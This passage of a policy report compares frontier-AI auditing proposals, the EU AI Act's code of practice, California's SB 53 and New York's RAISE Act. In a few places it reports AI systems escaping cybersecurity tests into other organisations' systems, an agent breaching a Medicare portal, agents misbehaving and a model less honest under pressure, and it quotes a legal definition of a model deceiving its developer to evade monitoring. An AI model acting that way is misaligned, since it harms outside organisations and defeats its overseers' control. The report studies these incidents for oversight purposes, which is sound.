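Making evaluators more independent without losing expertise is difficult. People who understand how frontier models can fail have often worked at AI companies or trained with people who work there. The field is so small that a strict rule against social ties would leave few qualified evaluators. AISI has an advantage because the government pays its staff, but it too needs the companies to provide unreleased models. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and it was in early talks with Hugging Face. A company that works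 with several evaluators would find it harder to reward the most lenient one, provided they publish separately.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes making these private arrangements more like financial auditing. Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims against non-public evidence and look at the whole company, including how it uses AI internally and makes decisions. The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor has verified.

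At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. The paper describes level 1 as the best of current practice and recommends it as a minimum for all frontier developers. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and take a broader view of the company's risks. The paper says the leading companies should reach level 2 soon. At level 4, an auditor could rule out deception large enough to matter. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, and the paper calls for research into how to do it.

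These labels would have helped readers of METR's autumn publications. The misalignment review relied on a single company document. The acceleration assessment drew on interviews and internal data, so it looks closer to level 2. Both appeared on METR's website as assessments of the same company, and a reader who skipped the paragraph on access could give them equal weight.

The paper also recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. The disclosure rule would have dealt with most of the FrontierMath problem. Under the paper's proposals, audit findings would expire when the system changes enough to invalidate them, and a separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

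The proposal's weakest point is how auditors would be paid. An auditor paid by the company it audits has the same reason to be generous as a bond-rating agency paid by the bond's issuer. The proposal acknowledges this and calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but it doesn't settle on one. METR avoids the problem by refusing payment, but it's doubtful that a whole profession could run on donations.

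Another objection is that audits could become a formality. A company would pass, publish the certificate and point to it whenever somebody asked for details. The paper raises this concern too and proposes inspecting the auditors. Some of its authors also work for organisations that carry out evaluations, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to gain from more demand for audits. Their argument still deserves consideration, because few other people know the work well enough to write the standards.

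Audits would also leave the public trusting a conclusion it can't check. Readers who doubt METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring can't rerun the test, as they could with a published benchmark, and can only ask METR. Commenting on METR's new access, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, EconoTimes reported. The paper responds that much of the evidence should stay confidential and needs experts to interpret it. That is probably right for the details of a company's defences, but it is a poor reason to withhold an error rate, which most customers could understand without an auditor.

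The paper's list of risks includes ordinary errors that harm users, such as false medical information. But an audit team with a few months inside a company will look first at sabotage, hacking and stolen weights, and will probably never check the model's Welsh-language answers about medicines. Finding such errors takes many testers with unusual questions, most of whom no company would think to invite.

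## Laws that require disclosure or outside testing

The European Union has required developers of large AI models to document them since August 2025. California has required the largest developers to publish safety reports since January 2026, and New York will do the same from January 2027. These laws give developers less freedom to decide what to disclose and, in Europe, which outside testers get access. But they mainly cover catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, and require much less disclosure of everyday faults.

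### Who gets to read what in Europe

The EU's AI Act entitles regulators, businesses and the public to different information about a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page (wording of 27 July 2026). Regulators can ask for technical documentation covering the model's training, testing and evaluation results. Businesses that plan to build the model into their own products must receive enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The public gets a summary of the content used for training.

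Businesses are therefore the only parties outside government with a right to learn about a model's limitations. A Dublin firm building a chatbot for pharmacies could ask for this documentation, but a researcher who only wanted to test the same model couldn't. This makes some sense because the firm has its own legal duties and can add a human check where the model is weak. But the developer may still protect its trade secrets, and the pharmacies depend on the firm to pass on what it learns.

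The public summary of training content is useful to writers and artists who want to know whether a company used their work, but it doesn't show where the model fails. The amount of detail required in the documents for regulators depends on the model's size and risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Annex XI*, the Act's list of required contents. Developers of free, open-source models can skip the documents for regulators and businesses unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

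### The code of practice

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The people who led the drafting expected the chapter to cover five to 15 companies but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

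Before putting such a model on the market, a developer that follows the code sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. It includes all the test results needed to understand those risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also gives the model's standing instructions and the topics it should refuse. The developer can redact only what national security law requires. A developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter one first.

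The public gets at most a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The AI Office, but not the public, should therefore see the sort of examples that Anthropic left out of its public risk report in August.

The code also requires a developer to update its report before releasing a deliberate change that undermines its safety case, and to keep a log of what it changed and why. The log also goes to the AI Office. A researcher whose results suddenly improve could use the log to find out whether the company had changed the model, but has no right to read it.

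### Free access, for some

The code's rules on outside testing go further than anything in the American state laws. After releasing a model, a developer must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, that version's step-by-step reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't train its models on the evaluators' tests without their permission. It also promises not to penalize their accounts or take them to court for testing the model or publishing what they find.

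In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This arrangement is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it protects only the evaluators the company selects. The company must publish its selection criteria.

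Free access saves those selected the API fees, which can reach tens of thousands of dollars for tests of agents. But the researcher testing advice about medicines in Welsh would have a weak case for it. The four risks named in the chapter are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must look for other systemic risks too, and public health is one of the areas they must consider. But a systemic risk has to arise from the abilities of the most advanced models, and bad advice in Welsh results from a lack of ability.

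Outsiders also have to test the model before release, unless it is no riskier than an earlier one or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Some evaluators have had only days, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra, which is much less than the code suggests. OpenAI may still have complied, because the 20 days is an example rather than a fixed minimum, and other evaluators may have had longer.

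### The first use of the EU's powers

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls.

In October 2026, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about models that had escaped from cybersecurity tests and entered other organisations' systems, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), a Chinese news summary. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the first test of the Act's enforcement. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered these incidents.

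*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December. Formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The inquiry is about how the companies contain their models, so it may reveal little about whether their documentation is good enough.

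### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) distinguishes "frontier developers", which have trained such a model, from "large" ones, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it judges and manages catastrophic risk, and must follow it. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model in one of a few specified ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

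Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report lists the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their tests for catastrophic risk, the results and the extent of outside involvement. All of this can go in an ordinary system card. A developer whose model supports Welsh, for example, would have to list the language but wouldn't have to report how often the model makes mistakes in it.

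DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how New York came to copy most of California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with the California law. The final text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

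| | EU AI Act and safety code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Public gets | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risks | Framework and transparency reports | Framework and transparency reports |
| Regulator also gets | Full Model Report | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
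| Outside testing before release | Expected, with exceptions | Optional | Optional |
| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 3% of yearly sales | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California requires developers to publish information that the EU has them send to regulators, which DWT (2025) noted as the main difference between the two. The EU requires far more information, however.

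California and New York both let developers decide whether to use outside evaluators. Developers only have to describe their approach and state how far outsiders took part, if at all. A version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law has no such requirement. New York's legislators also dropped an audit requirement before passing their bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

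New York's version may still be stronger because it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write new rules, including on what developers must report or publish.

Neither state requires a transparency report for a model that a company uses only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2. The company sends the state a confidential summary of the risks instead, and both laws exempt those summaries from public records requests. Anthropic told the public more about Model 2 than either law would have required.

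### What counts as an incident

Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. According to Information Age, an OpenAI agent had also breached an Australian Medicare portal in June, and the Australian government learned of it only in September.

California's reporting duty would probably not have covered the Medicare breach. The state defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

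- someone gains access to a model's weights or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

Only the last of these could plausibly apply, since Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the breach minor, and even that would require the agent to have deceived OpenAI. New York uses the same definition, so its 72-hour deadline wouldn't have helped.

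The European code is broader. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, after learning that their model was involved. They have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These reports go to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national regulators in Europe. Neither the code nor the two state laws set a deadline for telling the victim, so a European hospital in the same position might have to hear about the breach from its regulator.

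Incident reports to the two states are also confidential. California will publish a yearly summary from 2027, and New York's office will send one to the state's political leaders from 2028, both without names. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report honestly, and it keeps details of unfixed flaws from attackers. But OpenAI's list of 19 described cases was useful because outside researchers can learn more from it than from a yearly total, although they can't tell from a company's own list what it left off.

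### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law that requires disclosure or outside testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave the testing to independent organisations, whereas the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used, even internally. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

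None of these bills would override stronger state laws. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act from July aimed to spare companies from differing state rules by setting uniform national standards, including model cards and independent audits. DWT notes that the state laws could still be challenged, because an executive order from President Trump tells federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome. It says California's and New York's could be prime targets.

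Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised the White House that they will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit. Each company will also choose its own auditor, which creates the usual conflict of interest.

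### What investors are owed

Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus falls under the Securities Act of 1933. An American company that sells shares to the public has to describe the main risks of investing in it. Section 11 of the Act lets buyers sue if the offering documents contain a false statement that matters to investors or leave out a fact needed to keep the documents from being misleading, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. SB 53 is milder. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

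The law on prospectuses therefore gives a company a much stronger reason not to leave things out. But it protects investors, who care about different faults than the model's users do. A prospectus should list a fault as a risk factor if it could lead to large lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. Wrong advice in Welsh about medicines probably wouldn't qualify, even if it badly hurt one patient.

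Risk factors also tend to be general. Companies protect themselves by warning that almost anything might go wrong, and testers can't check a statement as broad as "the product may contain errors." Anthropic's system cards are more useful to testers. For example, the card that reports that Fable 5.1 is less honest under pressure also describes the kind of instruction that triggers this. That detail helps customers, who need to know when the fault occurs, whereas investors need to know whether it threatens the business.

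### Have the cards changed?

The new rules would have affected only some of the late and missing model cards of 2025. California requires the report at or before release, so publishing a card a month late, as xAI did for Grok 4, would now break the law if the model passed the computing threshold. Google could still make a version of its argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, because SB 53 doesn't count giving others a model mainly for evaluation as releasing it. That argument would be weak for a model that many people were using for ordinary work.

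OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it wasn't a frontier model. Under SB 53, whether a model counts as frontier depends on how much computing power was used to train it, not on how it compares with the best models. Developers often keep that figure secret, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether releasing a model without a card breaks the law.

The laws' effect so far on what companies write is harder to establish. Anthropic's cards were growing quickly before any of these duties began, so the laws can't have started that growth. xAI's disclosures fit the legal explanation better. xAI published its card for Grok 4 in the month the EU's duties began, and its first extensive documentation, for Grok 4.6, in the month enforcement began. But this evidence is only two dates from one company, and xAI may have been answering its critics or trying to win business customers.

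A good study would compare models just above the threshold with models just below it, before and after January 2026. It would record when each model's card appeared and whether it gave failure rates or only general warnings. Secret computing figures would again be an obstacle, and transparency scores alone wouldn't be enough because the questions change between editions.

### Compliance writing

People often worry that companies will write compulsory reports to satisfy lawyers. SB 53 gives some reason for this worry, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million and so has an incentive to promise little. A developer could easily break a promise to stop deployment if a model scores above 40% on a particular test, so it may instead promise to "take appropriate measures", which is nearly impossible to break. New York asks developers to describe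 their methods "in detail", which may help if its new office insists on that detail.

Developers also choose most of the tests they must summarise, and a duty to publish results may lead them to test less, as in Dranove and Jin's example of a drug company. To prevent this, the European code requires state-of-the-art tests, serious efforts to bring out a model's full ability, and outside evaluators. The two state laws mostly require developers to report on whatever their own frameworks call for.

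Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure-centred rules adequately address catastrophic risk. The question is fair, since preventing disasters takes more than disclosure. For people who only want to know what a company knows, the law's narrow scope is a more serious limit. Grossman thought a ban on lying could be enough to bring out the truth, but California's ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its own framework. A misleading claim about medical accuracy would fall under ordinary consumer law instead.

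### Trade secrets

Both states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the original for five years. This is better than letting developers remove information without notice, but nobody outside the company routinely checks that a redaction was necessary. A developer could remove an error rate as a trade secret, and the state might never ask to see it.

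Europe deals with this objection better by giving the regulator the full report under confidentiality rules that let a company protect its methods from rivals. This works only if the AI Office has enough people to read what it receives. The code's lead drafters wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, paid well enough to compete with AI companies for talent.

### Small developers

The laws mostly don't require a 319-page system card from a start-up with ten employees, which couldn't write one. Training a model with 10²⁶ calculations would take 10,000 chips about 290 days if each did 400 trillion useful calculations a second, and would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour per chip. A company that only builds on someone else's model isn't a frontier developer in either state. A company that does train such a model is still exempt from the framework duty, and from the civil penalties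 in California's law, unless its revenue exceeds $500 million.

The EU's lower threshold covers more companies, but the code lets small and medium-sized ones write shorter reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. A small developer may still need a lawyer to find out which duties apply. It could meet most of California's basic reporting duty on a single page because the duty has only seven required items. Unlike the original model cards, that page wouldn't have to include test results or known weaknesses.
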